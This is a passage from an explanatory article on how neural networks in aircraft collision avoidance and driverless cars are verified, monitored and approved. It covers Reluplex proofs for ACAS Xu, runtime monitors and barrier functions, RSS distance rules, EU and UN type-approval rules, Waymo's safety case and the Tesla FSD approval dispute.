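- difference in heading at least 3.10 radians, where π would be exactly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, and the intruder's at least 960

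To search for a violation, the solver adds the condition that the score for "clear of conflict" is no higher than any of the other four. An input that satisfies all of these inequalities is a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property for the whole range, including the infinitely many points between the table's grid points.

### Splitting the ReLU cases

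Without the ReLUs, a network would be a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, would find the answer quickly. Each ReLU adds two cases. If its input is positive, it is active and outputs that input unchanged. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so a solver could try every combination, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly.

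Reluplex saves time by splitting cases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has one input, *x*, and two ReLUs. One receives *x*, the other receives −*x*, and the network adds their outputs. Suppose we want to know whether an *x* between 0 and 1 can produce a total of at least 0.5. The solver starts with every value at zero and raises the total to 0.5. To match that total, it raises the first ReLU's output to 0.5. That output is now inconsistent with the ReLU's input, which is still zero, so the solver raises the input, and with it *x*, to 0.5. The other ReLU's input becomes −0.5, so its output of zero is still correct. The solver has found an example without splitting any cases.

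Splitting becomes useful if *x* can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and the question is whether the total can reach 1.5. Each ReLU can return up to 1, so their separate limits would allow a total of 2. The solver splits the ReLU that receives *x* into two cases. If it is active, *x* is positive, the other ReLU returns zero, and the total is *x*, which is at most 1. If it is inactive, *x* is zero or negative, and the total is −*x*, which is also at most 1. The total therefore cannot reach 1.5 for any input in the range.

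When verifying the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split a ReLU into cases only after five attempts to repair it. Splitting about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to resolve the rest. Proving property φ₃ for 42 networks took less than eight hours in total.

### What Reluplex proved

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, most of them on only some of the networks.

| Property | Networks | Result |
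|---|---|---|
| φ₁: for a distant and much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | proved for 41, out of time for 4 |
| φ₂: in the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 |
| φ₃: no "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching | 42 | proved |
| φ₄: no "clear of conflict" if the intruder is straight ahead and flying the same way more slowly | 42 | proved |
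| φ₅: strong right turn if the intruder is near and coming from the left | 1 | proved |
| φ₆: "clear of conflict" if the intruder is far enough away | 1 | proved |
| φ₇: no strong turn if the vertical separation is large | 1 | out of time |
| φ₈: with large vertical separation after a weak left turn, either "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | counterexample |
| φ₉: strong left turn for a nearby intruder, even after a weak right turn | 1 | proved |
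| φ₁₀: "clear of conflict" for a distant intruder, after a strong left turn | 1 | proved |

A person still has to decide whether a counterexample means the network or the property is wrong. Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 violations of φ₂, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice and may do so even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to φ₈ was a real error. The network's output there differed from the table's, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

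### What verification tools can handle now

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. An annual competition compares its successors. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), ranks 13 tools. The problems still include ACAS Xu, along with VGG16, an image classifier with more than 100 million adjustable numbers, and vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The rules allow at most six hours for an entire set of problems, whereas Reluplex ran for more than four days on φ₁ alone.

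The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, uses graphics processors to calculate upper and lower limits for the values in each layer, and splits the problem into cases only where these limits are too loose to give an answer. It also handles many functions other than ReLUs.

Larger networks are also checked for different properties. For an image classifier, the usual property is that the answer stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. This is useful protection against noise or tampering, but it doesn't cover pictures that differ more from the original. Nobody can write "there is a pedestrian in this picture" as inequalities over pixels, so the tools cannot prove that a camera network finds every pedestrian.

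The tools can also be wrong. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a correct one. Rounding is a particular difficulty because many proofs assume exact arithmetic. Katz and colleagues warned that Reluplex did not fully guarantee its results for this reason. Until 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that slightly overstepped the stated limits, so two contradictory answers could both count as correct. The new rules are stricter, but Ladner and colleagues concede that a result very close to a limit can still depend on the software that runs the network. A developer who uses such a proof for certification should therefore prove the property with some margin.

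### What the ten properties leave out

A proof covers only the properties that someone has written down. All ten ACAS Xu properties concern a single piece of advice, but whether an aircraft avoids a collision depends on a sequence of turns. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tested the whole sequence. They started from situations in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude and worked backwards one second at a time, keeping only the earlier positions from which the networks' advice would lead there. Some of these paths began outside the system's range, so two aircraft could start far apart, follow the advice exactly and still collide.

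This happened even though Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight. They could prove that a version of the system that rounds its inputs to a grid was safe once they restricted the aircraft's own speed. Restricting the speed is the same remedy as narrowing a car's operational design domain.

The average agreement between the networks and the table also obscures how often they disagree when the advice matters most, which is when the table calls for a turn. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compares the table with five of the networks that Katz and colleagues had used. The networks agreed with the table in 92 to 99% of situations where it gives "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70% of those where it calls for a turn. The networks come from an early prototype, which may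 explain some of the gap, and a weak right turn instead of a strong one need not cause a collision.

One answer is to check the network against the entire table. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, divided the possible encounters into boxes with table entries at their corners. A box passes if all the advice the network can give inside it also appears in the table for that box. A fast, approximate tool checked most boxes in about 15 minutes, and exact solvers, including Reluplex, spent another two days or more on the rest. The researchers stored the table's entries for the failed boxes as a "safety net". In flight, a simple check determines whether the current situation is in one of these boxes. If it is, the aircraft follows the table, and otherwise it follows the network. The demonstration covered aircraft at the same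 altitude, each with one fixed speed.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such systems for simplified, open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical advice. They ran the networks on every grid point and stored each error. The networks were right at 99.65% of the horizontal points and 97.77% of the vertical ones. The complete systems needed about 5 MB and 223 MB. A worse network would have been just as safe but would have needed a larger table of errors. The guarantee applies only to the grid points, and the system rounds every real encounter to the nearest one. The full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points in each part of its table, compared with about 54,000 in the simplified horizontal version.

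Boniol and colleagues replace the network with a binary decision diagram built from the table. The diagram is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that stores repeated parts only once. Five tables of 944 MB each shrink to about 12 MB in total, and the advice is the same at every grid point. The diagrams do not keep the scores, which ACAS Xu needs when it faces several intruders. If someone solves that problem, the best safety-by-design measure for this system may be to avoid learning, following the rule that removing a hazard is better than guarding against it.

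A network that matches the table is only as good as the table. Boniol and colleagues report that four of the ten properties fail in the table for at least one kind of previous advice. Their evidence does not directly contradict Reluplex's proofs, because φ₁ and φ₂ concern scores, which the diagrams lack, and φ₅ and φ₇ fail only after previous advice that Katz and colleagues did not test. φ₈ holds in the table, which supports the view that the network was at fault in violating it. The four failures show how easily a sensible-sounding rule can conflict with the official reference, and engineers then have to decide which to correct.

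### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

Most learned components have no complete table behind them, but engineers can still limit what they do by adding a runtime monitor. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method used in Reluplex. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, sets out the idea. A complex controller with good performance normally runs the system, and a decision module switches to a simple controller, which engineers can verify thoroughly, when necessary.

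The difficult part is deciding when to switch controllers, because if the module switches only once the system is in danger, the simple controller may be unable to help. Engineers first calculate the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. At each step, the module checks whether the complex controller's next command could take the system out of this set before the following check. If it could, the simple controller takes over.

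The standards body ASTM turned this approach into a practice for aviation, F3269, first published in 2017 for uncrewed aircraft and later extended to other aircraft. It describes how to bound a "complex function", which may be a neural network, with a monitor and one or more recovery functions, such as climbing or returning to base. The developer has to show that the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions are reliable enough for the hazard involved, and the complex function can then meet a lower standard.

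The ACAS Xu safety net divides the work in a similar way, but its designers identified the network's errors in advance. A general monitor has no list of known errors, so it has to determine from the system's state whether a limit is near.

### When the monitor must brake

As an example of such a limit, suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 15 m/s (54 km/h), can brake at 6 m/s² and needs 0.2 seconds before the brakes act. It covers 15 × 0.2 = 3 metres during the delay and 15² / (2 × 6) = 18.75 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore brake when the obstacle is 21.75 metres away, whatever the learned driving software commands.

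The guarantee depends on those numbers. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s², it hits the obstacle at about 31 km/h. If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the car can travel another 1.5 metres between checks, so the designer has to add that distance to the limit.

A monitor that only switches between normal driving and full braking would be unpleasant to ride with. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual. Engineers choose a function *h*(*x*) of the system's state *x* that is positive while there is room to spare and zero at the limit. The requirement is

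d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but at most at a rate proportional to what is left. If it starts at *h*₀, it is still at least *h*₀e^(−α*t*) after *t* seconds, so it never falls below zero.

For the car, if we ignore reaction time, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance. Let α be 0.5 per second. At 15 m/s and 48.75 metres from the obstacle, *h* is 30 metres and the inequality only forbids the car to speed up. At 33.75 metres and the same speed, it requires braking at 3 m/s² or more. At 18.75 metres, it requires the full 6 m/s². A filter passes on the learned software's command if it satisfies the inequality, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest command that does. A larger α lets the car come closer before the filter intervenes, but the car must brake harder.

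The calculation works only if the car can carry out the required command. If the designer had assumed braking of 8 m/s², the filter would command more braking than a car limited to 6 m/s² can deliver, and the proof would no longer apply.

### Safe-distance rules for cars

Traffic adds other road users who move and brake. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Its rule for following another car is

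distance = *v*ᵣ*t* + ½*at*² + (*v*ᵣ + *at*)² / (2*b*) − *v*₍f₎² / (2*B*),

or zero if the result is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*₍f₎ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *t* is the rear car's reaction time. The rear car may speed up at a rate of up to *a* during that time, and then brakes at *b* or harder. The front car brakes at *B* at most.

If the front car is stationary and the rear car does not speed up, the formula gives the 21.75 metres of the earlier example. If both cars travel at 15 m/s, with *a* = 2, *b* = 6 and *B* = 8 m/s², the required gap is only 8.7 metres, because the front car also moves forward while braking. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the required gap rises to 11.6 metres.

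RSS has further rules for cutting in, right of way and limited visibility. Its central claim is that a car that follows the rules will not cause a collision as long as the assumptions about its own brakes and about other road users hold. Cruise's accident in San Francisco shows the limits of this claim. A rule that lets a car assume that pedestrians move at walking or running speed does not require it to keep clear of a pedestrian whom another car may throw into its lane.

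IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard from the engineering association IEEE, lists the assumptions that a safety model for automated driving must consider about other road users in common situations, such as how fast they may go and how hard they may brake. It does not prescribe values for these assumptions or a formula for the distance. RSS can supply the formula, and an assessor can use IEEE 2846 to check whether the developer has left out an assumption that the formula needs.

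### Safe without an explanation

The proofs and monitors justify safety without explaining how a network reaches its output. Reluplex needed about 1.5 million case splits for φ₁, and an engineer who read through them would not find out what the networks have learned about distant aircraft. The argument for braking at 21.75 metres does not involve the driving software and would be the same with a person at the wheel.

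A developer who retrains a network has to repeat the proof, because it depends on the exact weights. The safety argument for a runtime monitor still holds after retraining as long as the car, the sensors and the monitor stay the same, whereas test driving has to start again from zero with every new version.

An explanation can still help engineers repair the error behind φ₈ or find out why a monitor keeps intervening. European regulators have not yet accepted proofs and monitors as sufficient for the most critical functions. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the EU's aviation regulator is exploring proofs and monitors as ways to show compliance, but is initially excluding learned components from the two highest assurance levels.

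### What the monitor can see

The braking rule assumes that the measured distance is accurate. If the monitor's sensors place the obstacle two metres too far away, the car in the example hits it at about 18 km/h. If the distance comes from a neural network, the monitor depends on the kind of component it was meant to guard against.

In Tempe, for example, a monitor that relied on the paths Uber's software predicted would have detected no conflict until about 1.5 seconds before impact.

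Developers can give the monitor its own sensors and a simpler task. A driving system has to determine whether an object is a cyclist and where it is going, but a monitor may only have to detect whether something solid is in the lane within 22 metres. Radar and lidar measure distance directly, and Uber's radar detected Elaine Herzberg long before the software had settled on how to classify her. Developers can also add the largest expected measurement error to the braking distance. The task is easier for aircraft because many of them broadcast their own position, and Christensen and colleagues assume that both aircraft in an encounter do.

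This reduces the dependence on learned perception but does not remove it. The system must still distinguish solid objects from steam, spray and road signs, and Werling and colleagues found that radar and lidar can miss the same stationary object. A monitor that brakes for every doubtful signal will produce false alarms. Uber delayed hard braking by one second for that reason, which at 15 m/s adds 15 metres to the stopping distance.

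### Limits that leave no room to drive

A monitor can be safe but too cautious to be useful. With both cars at a motorway speed of 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the reaction time and other values unchanged, the RSS formula requires a gap of about 27 metres if the developer assumes the rear car can count on braking at 6 m/s², and about 65 metres if the developer assumes only 4 m/s² to allow for rain. In dense traffic, other drivers will keep moving into the larger gap, and the car will have to fall back each time.

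Frequent interventions can also create new hazards. Sudden braking makes a rear-end collision more likely, and pilots who receive many false alerts have more work and may trust the system less. The designers of ACAS Xu dealt with this by penalizing unnecessary alerts when they calculated the table.

A car's developer has similar options. Restricting the car to dry roads or measuring the road's grip while driving would justify the stronger braking figure. A barrier function replaces some emergency stops with gentle braking. Better predictions of other drivers might justify a shorter gap, but the safety argument would then also depend on the model that makes them. One example is a structural causal world model, which represents how one road user's actions affect another's.

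All of these options still require someone to choose values. IEEE 2846 does not set them, so a developer can make a cautious monitor permissive by changing a single braking figure. An authority that approves the car therefore needs to see that figure and the measurements it is based on.

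## Approving driverless cars in Europe and at the United Nations

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets some of these braking figures in law for driverless vehicles in the EU. It governs the type approval of driving systems that need no driver and covers three uses: carrying people or goods within a predefined area, as a robotaxi or shuttle does; driving a fixed route between two hubs; and parking a car in a car park without its driver.

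The scheme began with a limit of 1,500 vehicles of each approved type that a maker may register per year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added technical requirements for automated parking as the first step towards lifting that limit, which still applies to robotaxis.

To get approval, a maker has to show that its system is free of "unreasonable risk", which the regulation defines as a higher overall risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain. A footnote suggests a target of one death per ten million hours of operation, though makers may use another measure if they can justify it. By the zero-failure rule, showing this with 95% confidence would take 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 1,500 vehicles running day and night would need more than two years to reach that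 total, so the authority has to decide on other evidence.

### Limits and scenarios

The maker chooses the operational design domain, and the vehicle must be able to recognise when it is about to leave that domain, for instance because of rain, fog, fading light or missing lane markings. It must then carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which means slowing down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², and stopping in the safest possible place.

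The vehicle must also perform the same manoeuvre after a crash. It must aim first to stop and then to reach a safe stopped state, and it may not resume normal operation until self-checks or a human operator confirms that it is safe. This wording might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, because the Cruise car dragged the pedestrian while trying to reach a safe place to stop.

Within its domain, the vehicle has to cope with ordinary traffic, critical situations and failures of its own parts. The regulation gives examples of road users and events that a manufacturer should consider, including a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's engineers had left this case out of their software's goals for pedestrians.

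Some scenarios come with numbers. At up to 60 km/h in town or on rural roads, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist who does so at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the vehicle must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For road users who cut into the lane, the required performance follows from a formula:

minimum time to collision = *v* / (2*β*) + *ρ* + *τ*/2

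Here *v* is the difference in speed, *β* is the vehicle's braking (6 m/s² for most vehicles), *ρ* is the 0.1 seconds it needs to start braking, and *τ* is the 0.3 seconds until the brakes reach full force. At a speed difference of 60 km/h, the threshold is 1.64 seconds. If another car cuts in with more time than that to spare, and was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, the automated vehicle must avoid a collision. A bus with standing passengers can't brake as hard without throwing them over, so its threshold is 3.63 seconds.

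In the San Francisco crash, the pedestrian landed 0.78 seconds before the Cruise car reached her at about 28 km/h. The formula's threshold at that speed is roughly 0.9 seconds, so if her landing counts as the moment she entered the lane, the rule would not have required the car to avoid her.

The listed scenarios are a minimum. The maker must also generate scenarios for other reasonably foreseeable dangers and document how it did so. The maker and the assessor have to judge, for example, whether it was foreseeable before October 2023 that one road user would knock another into the lane.

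### Tests, audits and reports

The authority, or a technical service acting for it, picks the combinations of speed, position and target for the tests, and it must carry out or witness a minimum set itself. It may not approve a vehicle on simulation alone. The track tests include a crossing pedestrian dummy, a fallen bicycle and several obstacles in a row. The vehicle must also drive over a manhole lid without braking harder than 5 m/s², a test for the kind of false alarm that had led Uber to delay emergency braking. On the road, testers check how the vehicle handles junctions, roundabouts and traffic officers' hand signals. They also feed false signals into individual units to see how the vehicle responds to a fault.

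These tests cover only a tiny part of the situations a vehicle will meet, so the authority also examines the manufacturer. The manufacturer needs a certificate for its safety management system, which covers how the company handles requirements, testing, failures and suppliers. The certificate is valid for at most three years. Uber's self-driving division would have had trouble getting this certificate in 2018 because it had no formal safety plan.

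After approval, the maker must still report crashes that cause injury or significant damage "without delay", certain other problems within a month, and its overall record once a year. The yearly report must show that the vehicles perform on the road as they did in the assessment. Officials may ask for the supporting data, which is a useful check after the Cruise suspension.

The vehicle's log must include collisions, emergency manoeuvres, the software version and, "as appropriate", the reason for each event. It does not have to include detected objects or predicted paths. In the Tempe case, that information came from Uber's own logs.

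### What the maker has to explain

The regulation often uses the word "explained". The maker must explain the system's functions, the outline of its software and the design measures that keep it safe, such as a backup system. The hazard analysis must cover the decision-making process behind emergency manoeuvres. Assessors then spot-check whether the argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the vehicle works as described.

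Nearly all of this is safety justification, but one clause comes close to requiring a model explanation. It requires the maker to list every input variable and describe how each one affects the system's behaviour. This is easy for the voter in the BMW example, but a network that turns camera images into steering commands has millions of pixels as inputs, and there is no useful description of what each pixel does. A maker would presumably describe each camera as a whole instead. The regulation does not say how much detail is enough, and it requires neither a post hoc explanation of individual outputs nor a test of faithfulness.

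The documentation also has a narrow audience. The authority receives the formal documents, but the maker keeps the confidential hazard analysis and only has to let the authority inspect it, for example at the maker's offices. The yearly reports go to the authorities and the Commission, while passengers get at most an operating manual.

### The public as test subjects

In *A Laboratory on the Road* (2026), Magnus Eriksson, a researcher at Lund University, argues that this scheme is a response to opacity. He starts from the sociologist Jenna Burrell's three sources of opacity: companies keep their algorithms secret, most people lack the training to read them, and machine learning works in ways that do not match human reasoning. He adds a fourth source. Some behaviour emerges only when a vehicle interacts with an open physical environment, so nobody could work it out from the software, even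 with full access and unlimited expertise.

According to Eriksson, regulators have responded by limiting where the vehicles may drive, by testing how the whole system behaves instead of how its components work, and by moving much of the assessment onto public roads and into the period after sale. The last change removes the boundary between testing and use. He concludes that the public have become subjects in a continuously extended laboratory, and that type approval manages the uncertainties by adjusting the rules and the technology afterwards, without ever resolving them.

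The point about whole-system behaviour is right for the learned components but too strong for the rest, given the fault tests on individual units and the review of the software's architecture. The claim about the experiment is harder to dismiss. No authority can settle the risk of death before sale, so some learning on public roads is unavoidable if people are to use these vehicles at all. Medicines are similar, because rare side effects show up only after many people have taken them. But pedestrians, unlike patients taking a medicine, have not agreed to the risk. The people who bear this risk also do not see the results, because reports on the experiment stay with officials.

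### The United Nations rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted rules for driverless vehicles that rely even more on the maker's argument. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries approve cars in different ways. One is a UN regulation for countries with type approval, such as the EU members and Japan. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles.

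The safety standard is again the absence of unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The German trade magazine Autohaus, in *UN-Zulassungsregeln für autonome Autos*, sums it up as "at least as safe as a human" and considers the demands on driving skill modest. The law firm Sidley writes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), its commentary on the January draft, that the rules do not set a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

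The regulatory database entry GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists what a maker has to provide instead:

- a safety management system
- validation by simulation, on a track and on real roads
- a safety case showing that the vehicle can safely perform the entire driving task
- monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are in use

Japan's representative told the Forum in March that the drafts relied more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. The EU regulation has the same elements, but its formula for cutting in also gives the assessor a number that the maker must meet. The drafts have fewer such numbers, so more depends on how well the assessor can challenge the maker's argument. In countries with type approval, the assessor is the approval authority or its technical service. In the United States, no official has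 to accept the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale.

All four items concern whether the vehicle is safe and how the maker knows, and a company could satisfy them with a network that nobody can interpret.

The starting date of the rules is unclear. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* gives late July 2026, but the treaty behind the type-approval version allows countries six months to object to a new regulation, so approvals under that version could hardly begin before early 2027. The international motoring federation welcomed the rules cautiously. FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the beginning of an evolving framework, not a definitive validation of the technology.

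### Inside Waymo's safety case

Makers rarely publish their safety cases, but Waymo has described how it builds its own. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues at the company, starts from the claim that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. It then divides the hazards into those from the architecture, such as a failed sensor, those from the car's driving behaviour when nothing has failed, and those from running the service, such as a stranded car that staff have to deal with. Waymo gives the argument and evidence for each claim, along with counter-arguments and limitations, so that a reviewer can see where the support is weak.

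One of Waymo's own studies shows what this involves. The company compares its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. In 2022 Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues took a small set of real fatal crashes, reconstructed them in simulation, and put each of the two in the place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The attentive driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. An entry in a safety case based on this study could look like this:

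| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car avoids collisions that others initiate at least as well as an attentive human driver. |
| Evidence | In reconstructed fatal crashes, the software avoided 75% of collisions and the model driver 62.5%. |
| Counter-argument | Human drivers failed in all of these crashes. Software might fail in situations that people handle easily, and those are missing from the sample. |
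| Limitation | The set is small, and simulated sensors may see more than real ones. |

The counter-argument is the most useful line for an assessor because it shows that supporting the claim also requires evidence from ordinary driving, where the software's peculiar mistakes would appear.

Waymo has such evidence in a peer-reviewed comparison that Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published in 2025. It covers 56.7 million miles (91 million km) without a person at the wheel, up to January of that year. They compared the cars with human drivers in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that led to a reported injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury. The difference was largest for collisions with other vehicles at intersections. Those with a reported injury were 96% rarer (95% confidence interval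 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common than among human drivers.

This is much stronger evidence than a test programme can give, but it comes from the company's own staff. The crash counts rely on companies' reports to NHTSA, the same kind of reporting in which Cruise left out the dragging. The results are also little use for comparing deaths, because at the US average of roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had fewer than one death over this distance.

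The comparison shows that the cars crash less, but not how their networks recognise a cyclist. Even without that knowledge, the crash record is sufficient reason to let the cars continue on the same streets. It is a weaker reason to let them into a city with trams and snow, because a good record does not show what produced it.

### Modelling what causes what

Researchers at the University of York have proposed structural causal world models to help with this problem. Such a model represents the system and its environment together as a network of causes and effects, with an equation for each quantity that states what determines it. A much simplified version for the Uber car in Tempe would be:

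- track history = *f*(past positions, label changes)
- predicted path = *g*(track history, label)
- braking = *h*(predicted path, speed, braking limits)

In an intervention, an engineer replaces one of these equations, leaves the others alone and calculates the effect. For example, if label changes no longer erase the track history, the model predicts a path across the road and the car brakes earlier. Driving records alone could mislead. If they showed that cars with stable labels brake earlier on average, daylight might be causing both, and stabilising the labels would then achieve nothing at night.

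The model should include the environment because causes also affect how other road users move. In the San Francisco crash, the missing link was between the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian and her path afterwards. A causal model with that link would have led Cruise's planner to expect her in its lane, but somebody would have had to think of including it. Causal models can therefore have the same gaps as a list of hazards, although an outsider may notice a missing arrow in a diagram more easily than a missing line in the code.

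The approach could fit into existing law, because the European Commission lets manufacturers base their safety analysis on established methods such as fault trees "or any similar process". The approach would explain to an assessor how the stages of a system produce its behaviour. The network within a stage could stay opaque as long as the engineers know how often and in what conditions it errs.

### Tesla's FSD (Supervised)

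The most public approval dispute in Europe is over Tesla's FSD (Supervised), short for Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system that falls outside all of these rules. It steers, brakes and changes lanes by itself, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, and remains legally responsible. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, states that a car with the system "is not self-driving".

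UN Regulation 171 covers this kind of assistance, but FSD goes beyond what it allows. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's general law on vehicle approval, which permits exemptions for new technology. The manufacturer must explain why the technology conflicts with existing rules, describe its effects on safety, and present test results proving that it is at least as safe as the rules require. A national authority can then provisionally approve the vehicle for its own country. Other member states may recognise the approval, and a committee of all member states votes on extending it to the whole EU.

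RDW approved FSD on 10 April 2026 after examining it for more than a year and a half. Electrek (2026) reports that the test programme included over 1.6 million km on EU roads, more than 13,000 customer rides and over 4,500 track scenarios. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it also carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own and compared data from test cars using FSD in Europe with data from recent Teslas without it.

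Even if all 1.6 million km had passed without a crash, one could conclude with 95% confidence only that crashes happen less than once per 530,000 km. EVwire reports a later figure from RDW of about 24 million km driven by nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with "no relevant incidents", which by the same rule would support a rate below one per 8 million km. But that depends on what counts as relevant. The record also covers the car and its driver together, so it may hide faults in the software, as the operators' braking did at Uber.

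### Speeding, secrecy and a postponed vote

Sweden's transport authority objected to the system's ability to exceed speed limits, which anybody could observe, and urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed that ability (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). In November RDW approved changes that Tesla had requested, including a cut from 50% to 10% in how far the system may exceed the speed limit (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). On a street with a limit of 50 km/h, that lowers the top speed from 75 to 55 km/h and, at a deceleration of 6 m/s², the braking distance from 36 to 19 metres.

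This only partly meets Sweden's demand, but it is a good example of safety by design. An engineer can cap the speed without knowing why the network drives fast, and an official can check the cap in an afternoon. RDW also approved a new name, Tesla Assisted Driving, that is less likely to make drivers think the car needs no supervision.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels-based road safety organisation, objected to the procedure. In *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), it complained of "an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors". In its letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, it argued that the vote amounts to a major policy decision on hands-off driving in towns, yet outsiders have no formal opportunity to ask questions or comment. In June ETSC (2026) asked ministers not to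 recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than Tesla had answered its questions in public. The first question was whether anyone had independently shown that the system improves safety without introducing new risks.

Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* quotes RDW's general manager as saying, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively", and reports that the Dutch had released no research or data explaining the approval. RDW says that it cannot disclose everything because manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information. This is a stronger reason to withhold source code than to withhold how many incidents occurred in the test cars, how far they drove and who was driving, since a competitor could do little with that information.

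Tesla's own statistics have met skepticism in Europe. Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes a letter in which Tesla pointed RDW to its safety report and claimed that more use of FSD "leads to safer roads". RDW said that it does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics, but did not say whether it had assessed the American figures. Gadget Review's *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved* reports that a Norwegian official called the figures "self-produced" and that an ETSC spokesman wanted a university to verify them.

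By early December 2026, the EU as a whole had not decided whether to approve Tesla's self-driving technology. Nearly a dozen countries had followed the Netherlands, and Italy was the most populous of these to have begun a rollout. Germany's transport minister supports approval across the bloc. According to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026), the committee held no vote at two earlier meetings and then moved its December meeting from the 1st to the 15th. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the population. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed Tesla must make further safety changes first.

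### Did anyone object to the black box?

None of the objections above concerns how FSD's neural network reaches its decisions, although FSD would be an obvious target for an objection to opaque models. Tesla describes it as trained on billions of kilometres of driving, and has said that a single neural network now handles most of the processing from camera image to steering command. Sweden objected to speeding. ETSC (2026) notes that the Danish motoring association FDM reported a serious error in how the system behaved. ETSC itself worries about drivers who rely on the system too much, and about evidence that outsiders cannot check. In Burrell's terms, the complaint is about corporate and official secrecy, and hardly at all about the gap between machine learning and human reasoning.

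The critics probably did not ask about the network because the answer would not have helped them, though they may also lack the expertise to ask. Sweden wanted FSD to stop driving at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. A faithful account of why it did so would have interested Tesla's engineers.

The software's opacity still affects the dispute indirectly. Outsiders can't inspect the software to see whether it is safe, so the case for its safety rests almost entirely on RDW's test results. While those results are secret, the public has to trust RDW. Publishing them, along with the reasoning behind the exemption, would answer most of ETSC's questions without requiring anyone to explain the network's outputs.

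## Europe's aviation regulator: explainability as a requirement

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft and aviation equipment in the EU. It asks for more explanation of learned components than the authorities that approve cars do. In its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, known as Issue 2, EASA calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess".

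Issue 2, dated March 2024, lists objectives that EASA expects applicants to meet. It is not law, but is meant to help companies prepare before binding rules exist. EASA can also apply the objectives to a single project, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it has done so for several manufacturers.

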